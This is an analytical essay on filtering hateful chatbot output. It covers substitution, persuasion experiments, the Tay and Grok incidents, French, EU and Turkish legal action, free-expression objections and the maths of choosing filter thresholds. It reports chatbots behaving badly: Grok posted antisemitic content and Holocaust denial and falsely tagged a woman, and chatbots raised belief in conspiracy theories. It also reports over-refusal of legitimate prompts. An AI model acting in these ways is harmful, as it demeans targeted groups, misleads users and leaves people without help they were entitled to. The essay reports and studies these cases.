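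The last reply is that people believe a product they trust. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants who trusted AI more changed their minds more, and an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory increased participants' trust in AI. But *Just the Facts* found that debunking worked equally well when the researchers disclosed the chatbot's aim or presented the conversation as a debate. Neither makes the chatbot seem neutral, so the facts seem to matter more than the source. The reply may work better for insults, since a slur from a school's homework app could seem to have the school's approval, but that is a guess.

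Reports on extremist groups cast some doubt on the assumption that people simply switch to another model. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and found that both main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning and reviews of past missions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that they used leading AI systems. If even an armed group uses mainstream products when unfiltered ones are free, many less determined people probably do too. However, most of what the former members described was practical help with fighting. A hate filter would not block that, because a question about a faulty weapon contains no hateful content.

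Neves describes similar behavior among other extremists. Some "sovereign citizens", who deny that the government has authority over them, share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Islamic State supporters have discussed "dark" language models and asked for advice on using them. The reports don't show how many extremists stay with ChatGPT and how many look for alternatives.

The strength of the marginal-risk objection depends on the route. It is strongest for a user who wants hateful material to distribute and so has a reason to keep looking. It is weaker for someone who is curious about an extremist idea, might accept a good answer from a mainstream chatbot, and would not bother to install another model. It hardly applies to the child who asked a homework app for a funny story about the neighbours, because that child was not looking for ethnic jokes, however easy they are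 to find.

### How much harm would a filter remove?

A rough formula shows what the answer depends on:

*harm prevented = hateful answers × recall × (1 − substitution) × harm per answer*

Substitution is the share of blocked hateful answers that users replace with equivalent text from elsewhere. The filter in the earlier illustration blocked about 14 hateful answers in every 100,000. If all 14 would have gone to people who wanted hateful material, and 90% of them found it elsewhere, the filter would keep only one or two hateful texts from being used. If all 14 would have gone to people who had not asked for them, substitution would be zero and the filter would prevent all 14. There seem to be no good measurements of substitution, and the harm per answer is almost as uncertain, so estimates of the total benefit are mostly guesswork.

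NetzDG is the closest thing to a real-world test, but it differs from a chatbot filter in two important ways. It applied to public posts, which could each have thousands of readers, whereas most chatbot answers have one. It also covered the platforms where people were already spreading hate, while a filter on one company's chatbot doesn't affect text from other sources.

A hate filter would also miss much of the persuasion that worries researchers. When Dukić and colleagues examined the riskier answers, the most common problem was that the chatbot validated a conspiracy theory. Direct incitement to violence was less common. An answer that tells a lonely man he is right to be suspicious, without demeaning any group, would get a low score for hate. A fact-checker may not help either, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that chatbots could raise belief in false theories using mostly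 accurate claims, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A hate filter is better suited to open abuse and ready-made propaganda.

Changing how the model answers may do more to limit persuasion than filtering its output. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, compared with about 12 without the instruction. It still debunked theories about as effectively. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, people who talked to it ended up believing the theory 14 points less. These results support giving models better instructions and training, but they are not evidence for output filters, which the experiments did not test.

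Blocking can also remove useful answers. Rabb and colleagues told one group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave them no counterarguments. Belief in that group fell only about 4 points more than in the control group, compared with 13 points more among people who heard the facts. A filter's stock warning is much like that label. It is therefore better than an answer that promotes the theory but worse than one that rebuts it, and a filter that wrongly blocks rebuttals could leave believers more convinced than they would otherwise have been. Müller and Schwarz suggest using language models to soften hateful posts on social media instead of deleting them. A chatbot could similarly rewrite an abusive answer, but softer wording would not fix a false claim.

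A mainstream company's filter also can't block the output of some dangerous chatbots. *You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) describes a warning from Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, that extremists might build a "terrorist chatbot" to win people over. They could use an open-weight model and would have no reason to add a filter. But Dukić and colleagues cite a 2023 official UK review of terrorism law as showing that mainstream models may be the bigger risk, because so many people use them every day. If so, even a small improvement to a popular product could matter more than the existence of a few extremist chatbots.

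Automated accounts that post in public are one of the better cases for an output filter. The people they insult may never have chosen to use a chatbot, as when xAI's Grok posted antisemitic replies on X in July 2025. If nobody reviews the posts, the filter is the last check before publication. The NetzDG findings also apply more directly to public posts than to private conversations. But a filter only works if the operator wants to avoid posting hate. Someone who builds a bot to harass people can run an open-weight model without a filter.

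## Why developers answer for what their chatbots say

A company may want to keep hateful answers out of its chatbot even if it doubts that they do much harm. The answers appear under its name, it can't choose who reads them, its business customers dislike unexpected output, and some answers may be crimes in countries where it operates.

Developers answer for what their chatbots say because a chatbot composes its own text. A search engine that returns a racist page is linking to someone else's work, but a chatbot's racist answer is part of the developer's product. Anyone can post a screenshot of it, and one such answer is enough for a news story. Even a good filter misses many of them. At the base rate and recall in the earlier illustration, a service that gives 100 million answers a day would still show users about 3,400 hateful ones daily.

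A publisher of horror novels can assume that its readers want horror, but a general-purpose chatbot serves a comedian, a grieving widower and a twelve-year-old who lied about her age, and the company often can't tell them apart. That is a good reason for a cautious default, but a weaker one for refusing adults who have proved their age and asked for something harsher.

Business customers have reputations to protect. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website can't read the answers before its customers do. The bank loses little if a filter blocks a harmless joke, but it could lose a good deal if the bot insults someone's religion. Advertisers put similar pressure on social media companies. IBM suspended its advertising on X, formerly Twitter, in November 2023 after the campaign group Media Matters reported that its ads had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. But customers who want predictability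 don't necessarily want strictness. A crime publisher can plan around a strict or lenient filter, as long as the developer doesn't change the cutoff without notice.

These motives lead developers to protect the company, and to protect the public only where the two interests overlap. Developers have a strong reason to block a tasteless but harmless joke, but little reason to stop a chatbot from politely agreeing with a conspiracy theory, because people rarely share screenshots of such replies.

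### Tay, 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter in March 2016. Users baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours of its release, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recounts. Some users had got Tay to repeat what they typed. Microsoft described a coordinated attack, but Peter Lee, the executive who wrote the apology, also took full responsibility for failing to foresee it. It made little difference to readers who had supplied the words, because they had seen a Microsoft product praising Hitler.

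### Grok, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shared Tay's weakness of answering strangers in public. X users can tag it in a thread to get a short reply. Musk promoted it as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning.

Grok's instructions had already caused trouble twice that year, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May, Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, promised to publish its prompts, and said it would stop employees from changing them without review.

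On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend, xAI added lines to the public system prompt instructing Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, another change took effect that the public could not see. According to xAI's later account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to "an upstream code path" added outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. "Upstream" presumably refers to the software that assembles the instructions and the thread before the model receives them. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on Tuesday.

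On Tuesday, after a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name had celebrated the deaths of children in a flood at a Texas summer camp, Grok linked the surname to "anti-white" activism, using a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. When another asked why, it approvingly described rounding people up, stripping them of rights and sending them to camps. It called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories. According to Engadget, some of the Nazi references were unprompted. Grok also connected the flood story to a woman in a screenshot and tagged an X account that appears to have had nothing to do with her, Michigan Public reports.

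xAI stopped Grok's text replies that afternoon and deleted the "politically incorrect" line. In the evening Grok's account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That describes an output filter or something close to one, and it suggests that any earlier check was weak or missing. Czopek asked xAI what it was doing about hate speech and got no answer, so outsiders don't know what the new check covered or where xAI set its threshold.

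On Wednesday, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI gave a more detailed explanation late on Friday. Its engineers had removed instructions one at a time to find the lines responsible, and they identified three. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was to write engaging, humanlike replies. In a hateful thread, reflecting the tone meant posting more hate. None of the lines mentions Jews or Nazis, and someone reviewing them quickly might have approved them, which is a good reason to check a chatbot's answers as well as its instructions.

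The timing supports xAI's explanation, because the worst posts followed the Monday night update and not the weekend's changes, though those changes pushed in the same direction. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation a flimsy excuse, and notes that the revised prompt again encouraged politically incorrect claims, this time only if empirical evidence supports them. xAI also insisted that the fault lay outside the underlying language model. This may well be true, but xAI is still responsible, because it wrote the outdated instructions, shipped the update, and let Grok post without anyone reading the posts.

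A week after the episode, xAI admitted that its newer model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme (Willison, 2025). xAI fixed this by adding a line to the prompt that ruled out web searches about Grok's identity.

It's hard to say how much the scandal hurt xAI. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned the next morning without giving Grok as a reason. On 14 July the US Defense Department named xAI as one of four AI companies with contracts worth up to $200 million each. Officials had presumably negotiated the deal before the scandal, so it's only weak evidence that a company can survive this kind of embarrassment, and the legal consequences have lasted longer.

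### Investigations in Turkey, Brussels and Paris

Turkey acted within a day, over different posts. On 9 July a court in Ankara blocked about 50 posts after authorities complained of insults to President Erdoğan, to the republic's founder Atatürk and to religious values. Cyprus Mail's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that such insults carry up to four years in prison. A minister threatened a total ban if necessary, but Grok was still available in Turkey a few days later, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Global Voices treats the order as another step in a long campaign of censorship. Turkish courts have also punished journalists over posts about the president, and a block the month before had cut a Turkish LGBTQ+ news site off from its audience.

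Poland complained to the European Commission about Grok's remarks on Polish politicians. Its digitisation minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that free speech belongs to humans, according to The Star's *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025). In September 2025 the Commission sent X questions about Grok, including some about the antisemitic posts, IT-Online reports. It opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, but by then Grok had also produced many sexual images of real women and children. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists those images as its only example of illegal content, though hateful posts could also fall into that category. As of late 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have published a decision on Grok.

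The French case is the most directly about hateful text. Paris prosecutors began examining X in January 2025, after a member of parliament complained that its algorithm was distorting public debate. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers, according to Newsday. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. The post had a million views while it was still online, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. The prosecutors added it to their inquiry.

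This came four months after xAI promised to stop hate speech before Grok posts it. A sentence about typhus and disinfectant contains no insult and names no group, so a filter looking for abuse might well score it near zero. Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy, because accurate histories of the camps also discuss typhus and Zyklon B. The filter would instead have to recognise that the claim is false.

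Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. GBH's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026) lists denial of crimes against humanity among the suspected offences, along with complicity in spreading sexual images of minors. Turki's *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (2026) reports that Musk did not attend a voluntary interview on 20 April. In May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges. Hendrix's *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (2026) translates their list of nine suspected offences, which ends with denial of crimes against humanity "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok". Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) adds that the prosecutors want the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In France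 this means that a judge has found serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, but it is not a conviction and doesn't always lead to a trial.

X denies any wrongdoing and calls the case political. CP24's *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026) reports that Musk also welcomed a report that US justice officials had refused to help the French. According to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026), Johanna Brousse, the head of the Paris cybercrime section, was still calling for a formal investigation of Musk in late August 2026, in a forthcoming book. No decision by the judges seems to have become public since.

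xAI has meanwhile tried to hold a user responsible. It sued someone it accused of getting around Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, as Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) describes. That argument works best for private requests by people who know what they are asking for. It works badly for July 2025, when xAI's own instructions made Grok copy the tone of the thread.

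### American and European law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from punishing speech merely for being hateful, though the government may punish incitement and true threats. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the government may not deny a trademark because the name demeans an ethnic group. The amendment restrains only the government, so a company may block whatever it likes.

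Whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech is an open question. One argument for protection is that people have a right to receive information, whatever its source. Another is that developers express themselves through the way they train and instruct a model. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered the question in a case about a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a companion chatbot from Character.AI. She declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Because she is a trial judge, her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

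Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides, so X is rarely liable for its users' posts. But the law doesn't protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information, and a chatbot developer's model writes the answers. A developer could argue that the substance came from the user's prompt and the web. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI, though judges need not follow their interpretation.

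This immunity matters less for ordinary hateful answers than for text that harms an identifiable person, because a company needs no immunity for lawful speech. When Grok linked a woman in a screenshot to posts celebrating dead children, for example, it made a factual accusation of a kind that can be defamatory in the United States too.

A 2008 European Union decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. They must also criminalise denying or grossly trivialising genocide in a way likely to incite such hatred. The decision does not cover sexual orientation or disability, although many countries have added them. OpenAI's definition of hate includes both, so it is broader than the European minimum in that respect.

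Legislators wrote hate speech laws with human authors in mind. If Grok posts a denial of the Holocaust on X, a French court has to decide whose act that was. It could be the company's, its executives' or that of the user who asked the question. Criminal intent is also hard to establish, because Grok has none and the executives may never have heard of the post. These offences generally require a public statement, so the same sentence could be a crime in a post on X but lawful in a private chat.

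The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids some of these difficulties by regulating the platform. It doesn't define hate speech and relies on other laws to determine what is illegal. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, identifies these duties as the basis of the Grok investigation. The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's features. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Launching a chatbot without considering that it might post hate could break these rules, though a single hateful post normally wouldn't. The DSA covers Grok on X because X is a very large platform. The duties are harder to apply to a stand-alone chatbot because the law was written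 for platforms and search engines.

### One product, several legal lines

Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France and insulting Erdoğan is a crime in Turkey, but both are lawful in the United States. A company that offers one chatbot in all three countries can follow the strictest rule everywhere, vary its rules by country, or apply its own rules and deal with complaints as they come.

Following the strictest rule everywhere is simple for Holocaust denial, because few companies want their products to deny the Holocaust anyway. But if a company also applied Turkey's rule on insults everywhere, a Danish satirist couldn't get help with a sketch about Erdoğan. The illegality of a text in one country therefore justifies blocking it there, but a company needs some other reason to block it elsewhere.

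Varying the rules by country accounts for these differences, but the company has to know where the user is. It also makes the company enforce bad laws along with good ones. Dealing with complaints afterwards keeps the product uniform and is reasonable for private answers, which few people see. For public posts it can be too slow, as the million views of the Auschwitz post show.

None of these laws can be converted directly into a filtering threshold. A hate score of 0.8 is an estimate that a text fits a company's definition of hate, whereas a court considers publicity, intent and likely effect. China is unusual in giving developers a numeric standard for their models' answers.

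### The case for freer expression

Free-speech advocates object that filters restrict a great deal of lawful writing. More than a billion people now use AI, many of them to draft what they publish or to find out what others think. If a few companies stop their models from writing one side of an argument, that side becomes harder to express. No parliament has voted for the restriction, and users can't appeal to a court.

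Many of these advocates rely on international human rights law rather than the First Amendment, which protects more speech. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state may limit this freedom only through a clear law that is necessary for a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights, and proportionate, meaning that no milder measure would achieve that aim. The covenant also requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement. It binds only states, but David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued in 2018 that social media companies should adopt the same tests for their content rules.

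The tests are hard to meet. The Rabat Plan of Action, a UN document from 2012, lists what to consider before treating speech as criminal incitement: context, the speaker, intent, content, reach and the likelihood of harm. A filter that checks only the answer can't assess most of these, including reach, which may be just one person for a private draft. The evidence that filtering machine-written hate prevents harm is also weak, and it's difficult to call a restriction necessary without knowing whether it works. Milder measures, such as answering with a rebuttal, are often available.

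In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), the Future of Free Speech, an advocacy think tank at Vanderbilt University, judged the hate speech policies of six chatbots too broad and too vague. Its researchers, Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama, then tested the chatbots with 140 prompts that covered disputed subjects but did not ask for hate speech. The chatbots refused about 40% of the prompts. All the chatbots refused to write a post against allowing transgender women to compete in women's sports, while most would write one in favour.

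That asymmetry is the most damaging result in the study, because a model that avoided controversy in general would have refused on both sides. But the tests date from early 2024, and OpenAI, for one, has reported fewer needless refusals since. The tests also don't distinguish trained refusals from output filters, so a looser filter threshold might not have changed the result.

The US government has taken up the complaint about bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Supporters see the government as a customer refusing to pay for a slanted product. The order doesn't cover private sales, but a developer that sells the same model to everyone may change it for all customers to keep the government's business. People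 who worry about unaccountable power over speech have reason to worry about the order too, since officials decide what counts as neutral.

### Editorial choice and the freedom to switch

Companies reply that choosing what their product will write is a form of expression, like a newspaper's choice of which letters to print, and that people who dislike the choice can use another product.

US law gives some support to the view that filtering is an editorial choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts under their own rules, and that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of views. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether the same holds if a company simply tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content. If the company leaves it to a language model to determine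 what is hateful, it isn't obvious that a person has made an expressive choice. Using a guard model with a vague policy fits that description quite well. A company that writes a detailed policy and carefully chooses its threshold has a better claim to be an editor.

A company that makes the editorial argument, calling its chatbot's answers its own expression, will also find it harder to tell a court that those answers are really the user's. It can argue more narrowly that refusing to write something is expressive even if the chatbot's answers are not, but that distinction is awkward to defend when the same system produces both. The right to choose also protects xAI's wish for a politically incorrect Grok as much as a rival's strict filter, so having that right doesn't make either choice a good one.

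Some people can switch chatbots more easily than others. An adult with a laptop can try a dozen in an afternoon, download an open-weight model, or write the essay unaided. A filter is a much lighter restriction than a ban from a social network, because it stops one tool from helping but leaves the writer free to publish. But switching only helps if the alternatives differ, and in the 2024 tests every chatbot refused the same post. Many people also use a chatbot that their employer or school chose for them.

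If users can easily switch to another chatbot, the complaint that a filter censors them is weaker, but so is the claim that the filter prevents harm. A company that argues both that users can switch and that its filter prevents harm has to explain which users can switch and which can't.

The commercial reasons for filtering avoid this tension. A filter keeps hateful text from appearing under a company's name even if the user goes elsewhere, and a user who can easily leave loses little. The difficult cases involve people who can't leave. A strict default is easy to defend for pupils because of their age. A historian has a much better complaint if their university licenses only one chatbot and its filter keeps blocking answers to their questions about Nazi propaganda.

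## How a score becomes a decision: choosing the threshold

Suppose a filter gives an answer a score of 0.3 for hate. If the filter is well calibrated, about 30% of the answers with that score are hateful, so blocking them all would stop about seven acceptable answers for every three hateful ones. Whether to block them depends on how bad it is to show a hateful answer compared with blocking an acceptable one.

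### The cost rule

Let *p* be the calibrated score, C_block the cost of a wrong block and C_miss the cost of a miss. Blocking does damage only if the answer is acceptable, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × C_block. Showing the answer does damage only if it is hateful, so the expected cost of showing it is *p* × C_miss. The operator should block when blocking is cheaper:

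*(1 − p) × C_block < p × C_miss*

Adding *p* × C_block to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the cutoff:

*p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)*

If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the cutoff is 0.1, and the operator should block the answer that scored 0.3. If a wrong block is nine times as bad as a miss, the cutoff is 0.9. The cutoff depends only on this ratio, so the operator doesn't have to measure how bad each error is on its own.

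The relative harm of a wrong block and a miss depends on the product. If a homework app wrongly blocks a joke, the pupil loses only the joke, but if it produces an ethnic insult, it could hurt the pupil and bring the school complaints. In a research tool for historians of Nazi propaganda, a wrong block defeats the tool's purpose, while a miss shows a historian something they have probably read before. The two operators could reasonably use the same filter with very different thresholds.

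### Where the rule fails

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated for the operator's own traffic. Developers often test filters on collections in which about half the texts are harmful. Suppose 90% of the texts that score 0.9 in such a collection are hateful. In a product where one answer in 1,000 is hateful, only about 0.9% of the answers that score 0.9 would be hateful, if hateful and acceptable answers otherwise resemble those in the collection. An operator who read the score as a 90% probability would block more than 100 acceptable answers with that score for each hateful one.

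The rule also treats every miss as equally harmful, and likewise every wrong block, even though a miss can be anything from a mild stereotype to a call for murder. Wrong blocks vary too, and may affect some groups of users more than others. An operator who can distinguish these cases can calculate a separate threshold for each.

Another assumption is that a correct block prevents all the harm, but some users may get similar content another way. Suppose an operator considers a miss nine times as bad as a wrong block and so uses a cutoff of 0.1. If 90% of users would replace a blocked answer, blocking prevents only a tenth of the harm. A miss is then effectively 0.9 times as bad as a wrong block, and the cutoff rises to 0.53. Because there are no good measurements of substitution, people could disagree widely about the right cutoff for this reason alone.

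The operator may also be able to send an answer for review instead of showing or blocking it. Suppose the operator assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong block, 9 to a miss, and 0.3 to a review that always reaches the correct judgment. Review then has a lower expected loss than showing the answer when *p* is above 0.033, and a lower expected loss than blocking it when *p* is below 0.7, so two cutoffs replace the single one at 0.1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested this idea with ResponseGuard, a small guard model for text and images. When the guard deferred the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. No company could have people review half of its chatbot's answers, so in practice the range between the cutoffs has to be narrow or the reviewer has to be a slower model.

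The harm from each additional error depends on how many came before it. One wrongly blocked answer is a nuisance to a historian, but five in an afternoon may make them give up on the tool. One screenshot of a racist answer can do a company nearly as much damage as ten.

Few operators could say with any confidence how bad a miss is compared with a wrong block. They can still use the rule in reverse, because any cutoff implies a ratio between the two. A cutoff of 0.02 makes sense only if a miss is 49 times as bad as a wrong block, and the people who chose it can check whether they believe that.

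### Ten million answers a day

In this invented example, a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are hateful. The operator can choose between a strict filter setting, A, and a looser one, B. The wrong-block rate is the share of acceptable answers that the filter stops.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong-block rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hateful answers blocked | 9,000 | 7,000 |
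| Misses | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong blocks | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 8% | 41% |

Moving from B to A blocks 2,000 more hateful answers and 89,910 more acceptable ones. That is about 45 acceptable answers for each hateful one, so A is better only if letting a hateful answer through is more than about 45 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one.

B is a better choice than A for an operator who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a wrong block, though either setting is better than no filter. A makes about 11 wrong blocks for each hateful answer it stops, but this average can be misleading because B would have stopped most of those answers with only 1.4 wrong blocks for each.

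The cost rule gives the same result. A blocks 91,910 answers that B shows, and 2,000 of them, or 2.2%, are hateful. If a miss is 45 times as bad as a wrong block, the rule's cutoff is 1/46, also 2.2%.

The break-even point depends heavily on the base rate. With the same recall and wrong-block rates, if 1% of answers were hateful, A would be worthwhile if a miss were at least about 4.5 times as bad as a wrong block. If only 0.01% were hateful, a miss would have to be about 450 times as bad.

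### Base rates in published chat logs

Companies rarely publish base rates for their own products, but researchers have released two large collections of conversations. One of them, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), contains a million conversations from a free website where people tried and compared 25 language models between April and August 2023. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message for hate in 3,591 of these conversations, or 0.36%.

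That figure includes users' messages. In the models' answers alone, the tool flagged hate in 0.11% of conversations with Vicuna-13B (529 of 490,712) and 0.43% of those with Alpaca-13B, two open models without safety training. It flagged only one of 29,971 conversations with Llama-2-13B-chat, which had such training. If these were base rates for answers, the break-even point between settings A and B would be about 10 wrong blocks per miss for Alpaca and about 1,350 for Llama.

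*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. The logs run from April 2023 to May 2024. OpenAI's tool flagged 0.14% of turns for hate, but it is unclear from the breakdown whether this is a share of users' turns or the chatbot's.

The invented rate of 0.1% is therefore plausible for chatbots of 2023, but these logs are a poor guide to any particular product. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) re-examined the English conversations from the model-comparison site, where OpenAI's tool had flagged 1.10% of users' turns for harassment or hate. They warn against treating such rates as typical of chatbots, because many visitors had come to test the models. Many of the flagged messages were exact copies of earlier ones, including templates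 for eliciting toxic text. The share of conversations with harassing user messages also differed thirteenfold between models. Most of this difference was already present in users' first messages, before the models had replied, so it came mainly from who was using each model.

A share of flagged texts is also not a base rate, because filters make mistakes. In the invented example, setting A flags 1.09% of answers and setting B flags 0.17%, although the true rate is 0.1% in both cases. An operator who knows the filter's error rates can correct for them:

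*base rate = (flagged share − wrong-block rate) / (recall − wrong-block rate)*

For setting A, this gives (1.09% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. The correction is unreliable because a small error in the wrong-block rate would greatly change the result.

Classifiers also miss toxic text, which lowers the count. Zhao and colleagues ran a second classifier, Detoxify, on the same logs. OpenAI's tool flagged 5.18% of the chatbot's turns as toxic in any way, mostly for sexual content, and Detoxify flagged 3.91%, but only 2.50% were flagged by both. When the researchers checked texts that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic.

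An operator can't get the base rate of hateful answers from test scores. In its safety documentation for the GPT-Live voice models, OpenAI gives GPT-Live-1 a score of 1.00 for hate on synthetic prompts designed to provoke bad answers, but cautions that such scores are not a guide to safety across all its traffic. To estimate the base rate, the operator needs people to label a random sample of the product's own answers. If 0.1% of answers were hateful, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten, so the estimate would still be rough.

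### Measuring and correcting calibration

Many guard models output a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" rather than a number. To get a score, the operator divides the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" by the sum of its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". The score lies between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean that 70% of the texts with that score are harmful.

The usual measure of the mismatch between a guard's confidence and its accuracy is expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the guard's verdicts into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of verdicts in its bin. Na found an error of 4.3% for ResponseGuard. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, reduced it to 1.5%. It divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant,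 so the texts stay in the same order. With a constant of 2, for example, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

An average error of 4.3 percentage points is probably small for a cutoff of 0.5. But an operator who considers a miss 45 times as bad as a wrong block needs a cutoff of 0.022, and the error is about twice that. Such an operator needs the low scores in particular to be accurate, and a low overall error is little evidence that they are.

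Calibration is worst where people disagree. *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a test set in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, includes texts labelled "sensitive" because no clear majority of annotators considered them safe or harmful. Criticism of Thailand's royal family is one example. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) expected three guards to give such texts middle scores, but the guards mostly scored them close to 0 or 1. An operator therefore can't pick out the disputed texts for a reviewer by their middle scores, and moderate changes to the cutoff won't change the decision on most of them.

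### Rules for picking a cutoff

Many developers set the threshold at 0.5. Under the cost rule, this is right if the scores are calibrated and the two errors are equally bad, and it is a reasonable starting point for an operator with no labelled data. Tasawong and colleagues found that it worked badly for two widely used guard models, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B. Both models' F1 scores, which are high only if precision and recall are both high, peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and declined as the threshold rose. For Gemma-3 27B, a general model used as a guard without further training, the threshold made little difference, and the model flagged too much at any setting.

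The most common alternative is to choose the cutoff with the best F1 on a set of labelled texts. F1 is twice the number of hateful texts blocked, divided by the sum of all blocked texts and all hateful texts. Blocking one more text with probability *p* of being hateful adds, on average, 2*p* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. With calibrated scores, the best cutoff is therefore half the best F1, so it is never above 0.5.

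This result helps explain the peak at 0.1. If the scores had been calibrated, a peak there would have meant a best F1 of about 0.2, but blocking everything already gives an F1 of 0.67 on a test set that is half harmful. The two guards' scores must therefore have been much too low for many harmful texts, and lowering the cutoff compensated for this. The test set covers harm in general, so the best cutoff for hate may be different.

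Choosing the threshold with the best F1 is useful for comparing filters when nobody has specified costs. Its drawbacks for running a product are that it implies a cost ratio nobody chose (at an F1 of 0.8, a miss counts as 1.5 wrong blocks) and that it depends on how many hateful texts the labelled set contains. In the invented example, setting A has an F1 of 0.15 and setting B has 0.52, so the rule would favour B even if the operator considers a miss 100 times as bad as a wrong block.

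The Youden index leads to the opposite choice. It equals recall minus the wrong-block rate, which is 0.89 for A and 0.70 for B. Recall is a share of hateful answers and the wrong-block rate is a share of acceptable ones, so the index does not depend on how rare hateful answers are. At a base rate of 0.1%, maximising it amounts to treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a wrong block. The index suits a first screening step that passes texts on to a more careful check, or traffic in which hateful and acceptable texts are about equally common.

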